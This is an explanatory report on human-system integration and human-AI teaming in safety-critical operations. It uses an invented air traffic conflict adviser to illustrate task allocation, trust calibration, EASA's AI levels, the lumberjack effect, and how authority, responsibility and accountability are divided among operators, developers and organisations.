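# Human-system integration and human-AI teaming in safety-critical operations: readiness measures and responsibility allocation

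## Operators, automation and human-system integration: the basic ideas

Safety-critical operations are activities in which a mistake or breakdown can kill people or do serious damage, such as flying aircraft, running a nuclear plant, treating patients, driving and using weapons. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, clinician or driver. Operators have worked with automation for decades. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. This definition also covers AI systems that advise operators or act under their supervision.

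Adding such a system changes the operator's work rather than simply removing part of it. An operator who used to solve a problem now judges the system's solution, and must still be able to solve the problem alone when that solution is bad. Sometimes the total workload increases. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also checked the computer.

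This example from air traffic control is invented, and its figures are only illustrative. A controller watches a block of airspace and keeps the aircraft in it a minimum distance apart, which controllers call separation. An AI adviser predicts which aircraft will come too close and proposes a solution, such as a turn or a change of height. It warns the controller 120 seconds before the aircraft lose separation, and its proposal is wrong in 2% of cases. The controller decides whether to pass the instruction to the pilots. On average, one proposal in fifty is wrong, but if the errors are independent, a run of fifty has about a 36% chance of containing none. The controller can therefore receive only good advice for a long time and then have 120 seconds to notice a bad proposal.

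### What automation leaves to the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers think of operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Parasuraman and Riley, who classified the ways people go wrong with automation in 1997, call designing this way without regard for human performance "automation abuse".

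Two jobs usually remain. The operator watches the automatic system, and takes over when it fails.

People find it hard to monitor automated systems. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people copy figures down without taking them in. A more serious problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was given the job for deciding faster and weighing more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear which decisions the operator should accept.

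Taking over is harder still, because automation removes the practice operators need to do it well. Manual skills fade without use, especially the feel for how hard to push a control and when. A formerly expert operator may make the process oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction is the cause. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is currently doing. On manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Takeover tends to happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

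This problem gets worse as automation improves, because failures become rarer and operators get less practice at handling them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators do some manual control during every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is not feasible, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

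The paper is a five-page argument that cites findings, not an experiment. Some steps are better supported than others. The limit on vigilance rests on laboratory work, but the paper reports only as a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

The air traffic adviser is also a milder case than Bainbridge's plant, since the controller still issues every instruction and so keeps some practice. Her remarks on computer advice fit it better. She noted that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge thought operators could respond manually when the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening, and she wanted automatic responses for failures that unfold within seconds. The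 120 seconds fall between these cases, where she recommended responses that operators have drilled until they can perform them without thinking.

None of this makes the operator the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to her own discipline, arguing that specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to limit human variability, yet few of those measures would work if people did not vary what they do. Bainbridge had noticed part of this herself, observing that written procedures cannot cover everything, so organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence where the instructions fall short.

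### Human-system integration and its domains

If automation changes people's work, somebody has to design that work along with the machine. Human-system integration (HSI) means designing a system together with its staffing, training, procedures, safety and interfaces, so that people can do the work with it. The US Army was among the first to organise this, with a programme called MANPRINT in 1986. Most projects before then centred on the technology and relied on training to prepare people to use it, according to *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers.

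HSI specialists divide the subject into domains. The table lists the seven on the US Department of War's current page, *Human Systems Integration*, with a question about the air traffic adviser for each.

| Domain | What it covers | A question about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Manpower | How many qualified people the system needs | How many controllers per shift? |
| Personnel | The knowledge, skills, abilities and limits of those people | Must a controller be able to work without it? |
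| Training | Instruction and practice on the job | How often do controllers practise rejecting a bad proposal? |
| Human factors engineering | Fitting tools, displays and tasks to human abilities | Can the controller see why it proposes a left turn? |
| Safety and occupational health | Hazards that could injure people or make them ill | Does the new pace of work tire controllers out? |
| Force protection and survivability | Keeping people safe and the system working under hostile action | Can the centre keep traffic apart during an attack? |
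| Habitability | Living and working conditions | Do light and noise in the room let people concentrate? |

The list of domains varies between organisations. A draft of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's (HFES) *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) adds the environment as a separate domain. NASA's *HSI Handbook* (2021) has six domains, including operations and maintainability, but no separate heading for manpower or personnel. How the domains affect one another matters more than exactly where their boundaries lie. HFES notes that a change of strategy in manpower, personnel or training frequently affects one or both of the others.

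The US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship shows how a decision about manpower can become a problem of health, and possibly of training. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) explains that the concept relied on a minimal crew to reduce operating and support costs. Automation was meant to make up for the smaller crew. The admiral in charge of surface forces told reporters that not all of it worked as expected on the first ship (Marine Link, 2012), and a Navy study had found the crew of 40 overtaxed in port and exhausted under way. On the ship's deployment to Singapore, the sailors averaged about six hours of sleep a day, according to a GAO study obtained by Breaking Defense. GAO also questioned whether so few people could keep up with maintenance and remedial training.

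The Navy also cut crews across the wider fleet from 2003 to 2012, under a policy it called optimal manning. Personnel costs fell for most classes of ship, but GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs offset the saving. Maintenance costs kept rising after the Navy partly restored the crews, so crew size may not fully explain the increase.

If control-room managers saw that the adviser saved time and rostered one fewer controller, each remaining controller would handle more aircraft and have less of the 120 seconds free to check a proposal. The display would then have to make bad proposals easier to spot, or training would have to make controllers quicker at spotting them. The engineers who built the adviser might never hear that the roster had changed.

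The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that AI development often did not follow good HSI practice. The Department of Defense's guidebook for testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists HSI, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework.

### Trust, reliance and the errors between them

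Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its performance justifies. If the adviser does well in clear weather but badly around thunderstorms, a controller who accepts its proposals just as readily in a storm is over-relying on it. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse, and they use "disuse" for the opposite failure of neglecting automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. After a morning of warnings about aircraft that were never going to come too close, a controller may ignore a valid one.

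Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect it. One controller may distrust the adviser but still send its proposals during a rush because there is no time to think of anything better. Another may trust it completely but ignore it because giving the turn instruction takes less time than reading the proposal. Predicting reliance from a trust questionnaire would give the wrong result for both controllers.

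Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast this with operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Increasing trust is a poor design goal because it would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship.

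Automation bias is giving automated output too much weight against other evidence. For example, the radar shows an aircraft still climbing, the adviser's proposal assumes that it has levelled off, and the controller follows the adviser. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that can result. One, the commission error, is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the adviser proposes a left turn into the path of a third aircraft and the controller sends it. Skitka's definition covers both people who never looked at the other evidence and people who looked but followed the advice anyway. The two cases need different remedies, because a clearer radar picture does not help someone who has seen the contradiction and discounted it.

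An operator makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, two aircraft converge in plain view on the radar, but the controller misses the conflict because the adviser gives no alert. The 2% in the example covers only wrong proposals. Conflicts that the adviser fails to flag would need a separate figure, and they are harder to count because the adviser displays nothing when it misses one.

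Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A typical case is a controller who is busy with radio calls and stops checking the automated adviser's proposals against the radar. Checking less is not a fault in itself, because a controller who worked out every solution from scratch would gain nothing from the adviser. How much checking is enough depends on how often the adviser errs and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

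These errors all do less damage when the operator has good situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The controller sees two aircraft on crossing tracks, understands that the lower one is climbing slowly, and anticipates that the proposed turn will bring it close to a third. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to build much the same picture, but a controller who only approves proposals has less reason to build it.

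### Teammate or tool

Human-AI teaming is work in which a person and an AI system pursue a shared goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. A radar display serves the controller's goal, but it is not a teammate because it neither changes the traffic nor adjusts to what the controller does. The National Academies committee similarly classes a soldier's gun, helmet and map as tools, even though the soldier depends on them, because a team member has to be interdependent with the others and act with some autonomy.

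The adviser is a borderline case that depends on how much it and the controller coordinate. If the controller can only accept or reject its proposals, they hardly coordinate. But if the controller can reply that the first aircraft must hold its height, and the adviser then looks for another solution, the two are adjusting to each other.

Researchers often use the term "human-AI team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) excluded 111 of the 252 papers remaining at one stage of screening because these used the term only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement further. The teams in the 53 experimental papers they analysed fell into five types, ranging from an AI assistant to groups on a more equal footing. They also criticise the usual definitions for giving no way to tell a teammate from a tool. For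 safety-critical work, the practical concern is that a result about an AI partner in a video game may not hold for a controller with an AI adviser, even if both are called "human-AI teams".

Some people, including Ben Shneiderman, would drop the word "team" altogether. According to the National Academies committee, Shneiderman doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, but it wanted to keep the word because it encourages designers to aim for mutual support, back-up and the ability to adapt together. It added that military teams have long included animals, and that members of a team need not be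 equal in authority or responsibility. Kim and Hutto (2025) go much further and describe people and AI as "near-peer partners".

The two sides disagree less than it seems. The committee notes general agreement in the literature that the human should be in charge, and cites Shneiderman in support. Their disagreement is partly about different things, since he worries about how the word affects users, while the committee defends it mainly as a guide for research and design. A designer can adopt all the committee's criteria without telling a controller that the adviser is a colleague. "Near-peer" is the riskier phrase because it blurs who makes the final decision, which has to be clear beforehand when only 120 seconds are available.

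### The order of work

To put the adviser into a control room, an organisation takes several steps, most of which depend on the previous one. It first decides who detects a conflict, who proposes a solution and who sends the instruction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a set of AI levels for dividing tasks in this way. The organisation then assigns authority, the power to decide or to override, and responsibility, the duty to see that something is done properly. Once it knows what the controller has to catch, it can add safeguards against over-reliance and test the controller and adviser together, including cases where the adviser's proposal is wrong.

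The test results inform the adviser's rating on the human readiness level scale, which has nine levels and describes how ready a technology is for its intended users. If the rating is good enough, the adviser goes into service. Monitoring starts the same day, because software updates change the adviser and the controllers' skills weaken with disuse. If two aircraft still come too close, someone has to explain and answer for it (accountability), and someone may have to pay (liability).

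## How to divide tasks between an operator and an AI system

The operators Bainbridge described were left with the tasks that designers could not automate. To avoid this, designers have to first consider who will do the work and what they are trying to achieve, then decide what the machine should do.

### From goals to tasks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a procedure for dividing tasks between users and an AI system in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance that shows companies what the agency is likely to expect. A company seeking approval first lists the people who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected skills. It then lists each user's goals and the main tasks that serve them. Next, it writes a concept of operations, which describes who does which task, how the users and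 the system interact, and the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. This document has to include scenarios in which the AI performs badly.

Designers often use hierarchical task analysis, splitting a goal into smaller goals until one person or one machine could do each one. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European research project, uses this analysis to examine the existing work, design the new division of tasks and assess its risks. The first phase also includes interviews, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. Interviews are useful because, as Bainbridge noticed, written procedures leave out much of what operators do.

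The designers then work out what information, time and skills each task requires, and what happens if somebody gets it wrong, before allocating it. For the invented air traffic adviser, the result might look like this.

| Task | What it demands | Who does it | If the adviser stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which aircraft will come too close | Constant calculation: 20 aircraft make 190 pairs | Adviser | Controller, with fewer aircraft |
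| Look for conflicts the adviser has missed | Regular scanning with nothing to prompt it | Controller | Part of the task above |
| Propose a solution | Geometry, aircraft performance, airspace rules | Adviser | Controller |
| Check the proposal | Knowing what pilots have just asked for or been told | Controller | Nothing to check |
| Send the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it | Clear speech and attention to the reply | Controller | Controller |

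Looking for missed conflicts has its own row in the table because one of EASA's principles is that a task can belong to the operator or the AI system, but not to both at once. If a single "detect conflicts" row listed both, each controller would have to guess how much scanning they still had to do.

The next step is to check whether a person can do the controller's share in the time available. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that the controller needs 10 seconds to notice the alert, 35 to read and check the proposal, and 15 to radio the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it. The aircraft then has to turn for 30 seconds before the danger is over. That takes 90 of the 120 seconds available. But if the proposal is wrong and the controller needs another 45 seconds to work out a better one, the total is 135 seconds and the aircraft lose separation. The division therefore works in the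 98% of cases where the controller agrees with the proposal, but not in the other 2%, which are the main reason for having a controller check.

This division of tasks fails when two alerts arrive at the same moment, even if both proposals are right. The controller needs about 60 seconds for each proposal, so the second aircraft would start turning just as it lost separation.

Measuring average workload would reveal neither problem. The designers could have the adviser warn earlier, but predictions made further ahead are less certain, so the controller would get more false alarms. They could have it prepare a second solution, though one based on the same wrong data may be wrong in the same way. Or controllers could drill a standard response, such as a change of height, for when they reject a proposal and have no time to think of another.

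Hand-overs need the same treatment. If the adviser shuts down and announces it, the controller must suddenly watch 190 pairs of aircraft without a list of the conflicts the adviser was working on. The last column of the table is therefore realistic only if the traffic is already light enough for one person, or if a supervisor can reduce it quickly. If the adviser instead keeps making proposals from radar data that stopped updating a minute ago, it does not hand over, and the controller has to notice that a hand-over is needed.

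### Choosing who does what

The table allocates tasks without much justification. Designers have tried to justify such allocations since at least 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They judged people better than machines at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, generalising from particular cases, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, deducing, and doing many things at once.

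Fitts's list is still useful as a first pass, since nobody would ask a controller to recalculate 190 pairs of tracks every few seconds. Some of its comparisons are out of date, especially those on memory and patterns, because Fitts was comparing people with the "present-day machines" of his time. A bigger weakness is that the list deals with one ability at a time. It implies that the controller should judge the system's proposals, because people exercise judgement. But if forty-nine out of fifty proposals are good, this allocation makes judging them partly a vigilance task, and people are bad at those.

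*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats the division of tasks between person and machine as a matter of degree instead of an all-or-nothing choice. It divides work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Its ten-point scale for decisions runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

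The air traffic adviser is highly automated in the first two stages, at level 4 for decisions, and not automated in the last stage. After choosing the levels, the designer considers how they would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjusts the levels if necessary. Parasuraman and colleagues applied this method to air traffic control. They were willing to automate information gathering and analysis heavily if the automation proved reliable, but in risky situations they would have the computer do no more than suggest a preferred solution, which is the adviser's level for decisions.

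The scale does not measure how the operator and the AI system exchange information. Two advisory systems could both score level 4 even if one displays only "turn left 20 degrees" and the other also shows that its proposal assumes the lower aircraft has levelled off. A controller who has just watched that aircraft climb through its assigned height is far more likely to catch the error with the second display.

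*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for dividing tasks based on how the operator and the AI system depend on each other. Designers list the tasks and the capacities each one requires. For every capacity, they rate whether each possible performer can do the work alone, can do it alone but not with complete reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it at all. They also rate whether the other party's help would make the work more efficient, make it more reliable, or be essential. The ratings show where the two depend on each other, and at those points the design has to make each party observable, predictable and directable.

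A controller can check a proposal, but not perfectly, and the adviser could make the check more reliable. To be observable, the adviser shows the heights and speeds it has assumed. To be predictable, it always warns at the same point and never proposes a kind of manoeuvre that controllers have not seen in training. To be directable, it takes instructions such as "keep the first aircraft at its height". The adviser also depends on the controller, which an analysis of only the controller's view of the adviser would miss. If the controller clears an aircraft by radio to climb and does not enter the clearance into the system, the adviser will predict the wrong path.

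The method's ratings are the designers' own judgements, its tables get long, and nothing in them predicts how many errors people will make. Each extra exchange also takes time, and the controller has only 30 spare seconds. The main practical evidence comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 26 teams controlled a simulated robot. The team from Johnson's institute used the method and came first, which is encouraging, but a good team could have won for many other reasons.

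The methods cover different parts of task allocation and can be used together. Designers can use Fitts's list to rule out clearly unsuitable allocations in an afternoon. With the four stages, they must decide separately whether a machine that predicts well should also choose or act. The interdependence analysis takes the most work, but it is the only method likely to reveal the unentered clearance.

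### EASA's levels

Regulators use levels differently, to decide how much evidence to demand. EASA's concept paper has three levels, each split in two. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, adds a Level 0 below them for systems that process information but have no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions. The last column of the table shows what the air traffic adviser would do at each level.

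| Level | Division of work | The adviser at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information in the background | Tidies up recorded traffic data |
| 1A | AI augments what the user can do | Highlights converging aircraft |
| 1B | AI helps the user choose; the user decides and acts | Proposes a turn, which the controller radios to the pilot |
| 2A, cooperation | AI can select and carry out actions in a preset division of tasks, under the user's oversight | Transmits routine speed changes unless the controller overrides it |
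| 2B, collaboration | AI and user pursue a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they go | Agrees to take over speed changes when the controller gets busy |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person safeguards it | Resolves conflicts while a remote supervisor monitors |
| 3B | AI decides and acts unsupervised | Resolves conflicts with no controller |

A system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it starts to carry out actions itself. The air traffic adviser does not do this, so it is at Level 1B. It would arguably reach Level 2 if its developers added a button that sent an approved proposal straight to the cockpit. At Level 2, the user keeps full oversight and can override anything the system does. Level 2 ends when the system gets full authority to decide and act. The next section covers who is responsible for each task at these levels.

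Level 2 is divided into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI helps the user accomplish the user's own goal, following a preset division of tasks and reporting what it does. It does not need to share the user's picture of the situation. In collaboration, the user and AI work together on a shared goal. Both must be able to share their picture of the situation and change the strategy or the division of tasks in real time, so communication is essential. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B because collaboration differs from anything in today's civil cockpits.

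EASA uses two more terms to describe what changes at that threshold. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that may be given to either the operator or the AI system, and the allocation pattern is the set the AI holds at a given moment. For example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might include access to the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude, and to nothing else on the aircraft. Its pattern in the cruise may be only to manage speed to hold the altitude, while its pattern in the initial climb also includes controlling the flaps and the aircraft's attitude. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The pattern is preset at 2A but can change during the operation at 2B.

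When the division of tasks changes during operation, the operator also has to keep track of who is responsible for each task. If the adviser took over speed changes ten minutes ago and handed them back during a burst of radio calls, the controller may believe the adviser is still making them. Then neither does, even though the software lists the controller as responsible.

In EASA's example of collaboration, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the task is to descend. The AI controls speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Lowering the nose makes the aircraft accelerate, so every movement the pilot makes creates work for the AI. If the AI has already closed the throttle and extended the airbrakes, it has no other way to slow the aircraft, and the pilot needs to know that before lowering the nose further.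 The pilot and the AI therefore still need to coordinate after dividing the controls, and an interdependence analysis would be a good way to identify what information each must give the other.

The levels also don't fully account for conversational advisory systems. A system that discusses options with the controller at length but never sends an instruction is still at Level 1, because the level depends on who carries out the action. Yet it would raise several of the problems of shared understanding that EASA associates with Level 2B. EUROCONTROL's paper describes a similar system, a cockpit assistant that negotiates with the crew over which airport to divert to while the crew remain in charge. Developers of such systems would benefit from using the guidance on collaboration, whatever the system's official level.

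### What the rules add so far

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Written in response to the EU AI Act, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, and also considers their safety impact. It initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and excludes systems that keep learning in service.

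Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA would at first accept no machine-learning component that needed either of the two strictest assurance levels for air traffic software. This limit on criticality gives designers a reason to divide the tasks so that the controller can still catch the adviser's errors in time. Errors then do less damage, so the adviser is more likely to stay within the limit. This reasoning fails if the controller is assigned this check but can't do it in practice, as in the 135-second case.

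The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude much of Level 2. EASA in effect answers that a user who can override every action has kept control. The strength of that answer depends on how much time the user has to act. A user can realistically override a speed change that takes effect over two minutes, but may not be able to override one that takes effect in three seconds.

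EASA's register of consultations shows that comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026. Six months later, the agency had still not issued its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also plans a second proposal to connect the general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The adviser would need that one too. Such a product is plausible, since *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

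Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems whose user is remote or absent during the operation. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page still labels the document a proposed issue.

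The draft describes two ways to oversee such systems, according to mefby's blog summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This depends heavily on the alert, because the person has not been following the situation and may know nothing about it. With delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. This avoids the problem of keeping a person vigilant, but somebody then has to show that the two systems do not fail for the same reason.

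Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and places 3B in 2050. For now, the most useful part of EASA's thinking may be its suggestion that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

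Many designers believe that more automation improves performance in normal operation but makes it worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. If the effect is real, the designer has to decide whether the benefit of each increase in automation justifies the greater harm when it fails.

The main evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It counted a design as more automated if it covered a later one of the four stages or reached a higher level within a stage. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people using more automated designs performed worse and had poorer situation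 awareness. These harms were most likely when a design went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

The finding is directly relevant because an adviser that highlights conflicts is on the safer side of that boundary and one that proposes a turn is on the other. However, Onnasch and colleagues summarised the results by statistical significance, which shows the direction of an effect much better than its size. Eighteen experiments is also a small number to cover four outcomes, and much of this research used simplified laboratory tasks rather than studying people doing their own jobs.

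In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge of the plant to rely on, so they may well cope with a failure better than a student who has just learned the task.

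Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effects but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). They argued that the study simulated a form of automation poorly suited to testing the effect, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly, and may have been too small to detect a difference. They also noted that the operators' own ratings did show some of the predicted pattern.

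The nuclear study's lack of a measure of routine performance is a serious problem, since nobody can rule out a trade-off by measuring only one side of it. The reply shows that the study was a weak test, but it does not establish the general claim, and whether the effect carries over to professionals in realistic settings remains open. Based on the laboratory evidence, a designer should expect some loss when the adviser is wrong, but the evidence is not nearly strong enough to predict how much.

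Whether an adviser improves results overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much worse controllers do when it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controllers working alone solve 97% of conflicts well. Real controllers do far better, but the lower figure makes the arithmetic easier to follow. With the adviser, they solve 99.5% when its proposal is right and only 80% when it is wrong. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they solve 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 99.1%. This example shows the lumberjack effect, since controllers do much worse with a wrong proposal than with none, but the adviser still cuts bad outcomes from 3% to about 0.9%. It would stop improving results overall only if it were wrong in about 13% of cases.

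A large lumberjack effect alone is therefore not enough reason to automate less. Designers can look for improvements in how wrong proposals are handled, since these are only 2% of the total but account for nearly half of the remaining bad outcomes. The calculation assumes that all bad outcomes are equally bad and that controllers would still solve 97% alone after years of using the adviser. If their skills fade, that figure will fall, which makes the adviser look better by comparison but leaves controllers less able to cope when it shuts down. Designers would need their own figures from tests in which they deliberately give controllers wrong proposals.

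### Whether levels mislead designers

Some researchers think the idea of levels of automation misleads designers. Dekker and Woods made this case in 2002 in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that both Fitts's list and the levels of Parasuraman and colleagues encourage designers to believe they can move a task from person to machine without changing the rest of the work. They wanted designers to spend less effort on deciding who does what and more on how people and automation can work together.

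A US Defense Science Board task force similarly recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense stop trying to define levels of autonomy, partly because such levels focus attention on the machine rather than on its work with people.

For example, a team that spent months debating whether the adviser should be at level 4 or level 5 could easily miss the unentered clearance and the 135 seconds, neither of which depends on the level.

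Defenders of levels reply that nobody recommended the use that critics attack. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it, and they made the effects on people the first test of any proposed level. Endsley (2018), in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, defends the level as one important design decision among several. This seems right as far as it goes, because somebody must decide whether the adviser can transmit an instruction by itself, however good the coordination is. Levels also let researchers compare experiments, which made the meta-analysis possible.

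But a method can mislead people even if its inventors included the right warnings, because a label such as "Level 4" is easy to repeat without them. The risk is greatest when one number describes a whole system. The adviser, for example, is highly automated at predicting conflicts but not automated at all at sending instructions. The risk is smaller when a regulator uses a level to decide how much evidence to ask for, as EASA mostly does, and still requires a concept of operations that describes the tasks and the interaction in each scenario. A team designing the adviser can take its level from the finished task table. If the team starts from the level and fills in the table afterwards, it is likely to give the operator the leftover tasks that Bainbridge complained about.

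## How to assign authority and responsibility before operation

A task table shows who does each piece of work, but not who may overrule whom, who must ensure the work is done correctly, or who explains the result to investigators if two aircraft come too close. If nobody settles these questions before operation, the easiest course after an accident is to hold whoever last touched the controls responsible.

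### Five things "responsible" can mean

Because people use "responsible" loosely, an assignment of duties has to distinguish between doing a task, having the authority to decide or override, being responsible for seeing that the task goes right, being accountable for explaining the outcome, and being liable for penalties or damages.

These can fall to different parties. Suppose the developer of the invented air traffic adviser releases an update with a fault in it. One afternoon the adviser proposes a left turn into the path of a third aircraft. The controller is covering two blocks of airspace because a colleague is ill, and sends the instruction after a glance. A pilot climbs sharply to avoid a collision and a passenger breaks an arm. The adviser performed the task of proposing the turn, and the controller had the authority to reject it. The developer was responsible for testing the update,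 and the supervisor for keeping traffic down to what one person could handle. The controller is probably the first to account for what happened, because the recording has the controller's voice on it. The employer's insurer pays the passenger. A form with a single box marked "responsible" would have room for one of them. (How much the controller's own choice contributed to the outcome is a further question, which the next section treats as a number.)

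Pentagon rules issued in September 2026 allow an AI tool to write code but keep developers fully accountable for the code's security, functionality and integrity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat the tool's code as unverified, and a person must approve any change it makes to a safety-critical function. Keeping developers accountable is sensible because a coding tool cannot be held responsible. But the rules also require AI-written code to be reviewed about as rigorously as code written by people. If the tool triples the amount of code and the team stays the same size, each developer has a third of the time per line while remaining fully accountable for all of it.

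### The double bind

The developers in that example would be in what the researcher David Woods and his colleagues call a responsibility-authority double bind. An organisation holds people responsible for an outcome but does not give them the authority to do what they think is necessary. People who have the authority but lack the means to use it are in the same position.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and managers at one plant told staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate, and they could face personal fines for errors. The official process for changing a procedure was slow, so workers kept the plant running partly by methods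 their managers had forbidden. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, called this a "covert work system", and one worker described it as doing "what the boss wanted, not what he said".

An AI adviser can put a controller in a double bind even when the controller keeps all their formal powers. The controller can fail by rejecting a correct proposal, accepting a wrong one, or correctly suspecting a proposal but not finding a better solution in time. Investigators already know the outcome, so any of these can look like the controller's mistake.

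Operators also learn which mistake their organisation forgives. In 1987 the captain of the US Navy frigate *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and its missiles killed 37 of his crew. The Navy relieved him of command. A year later the captain of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people, and the Navy did not discipline him. Other captains could work out which error was safer for their careers. Controllers would likewise learn that accepting a proposal was safer for them if their employer queried every rejection that delayed a flight but never looked into an acceptance.

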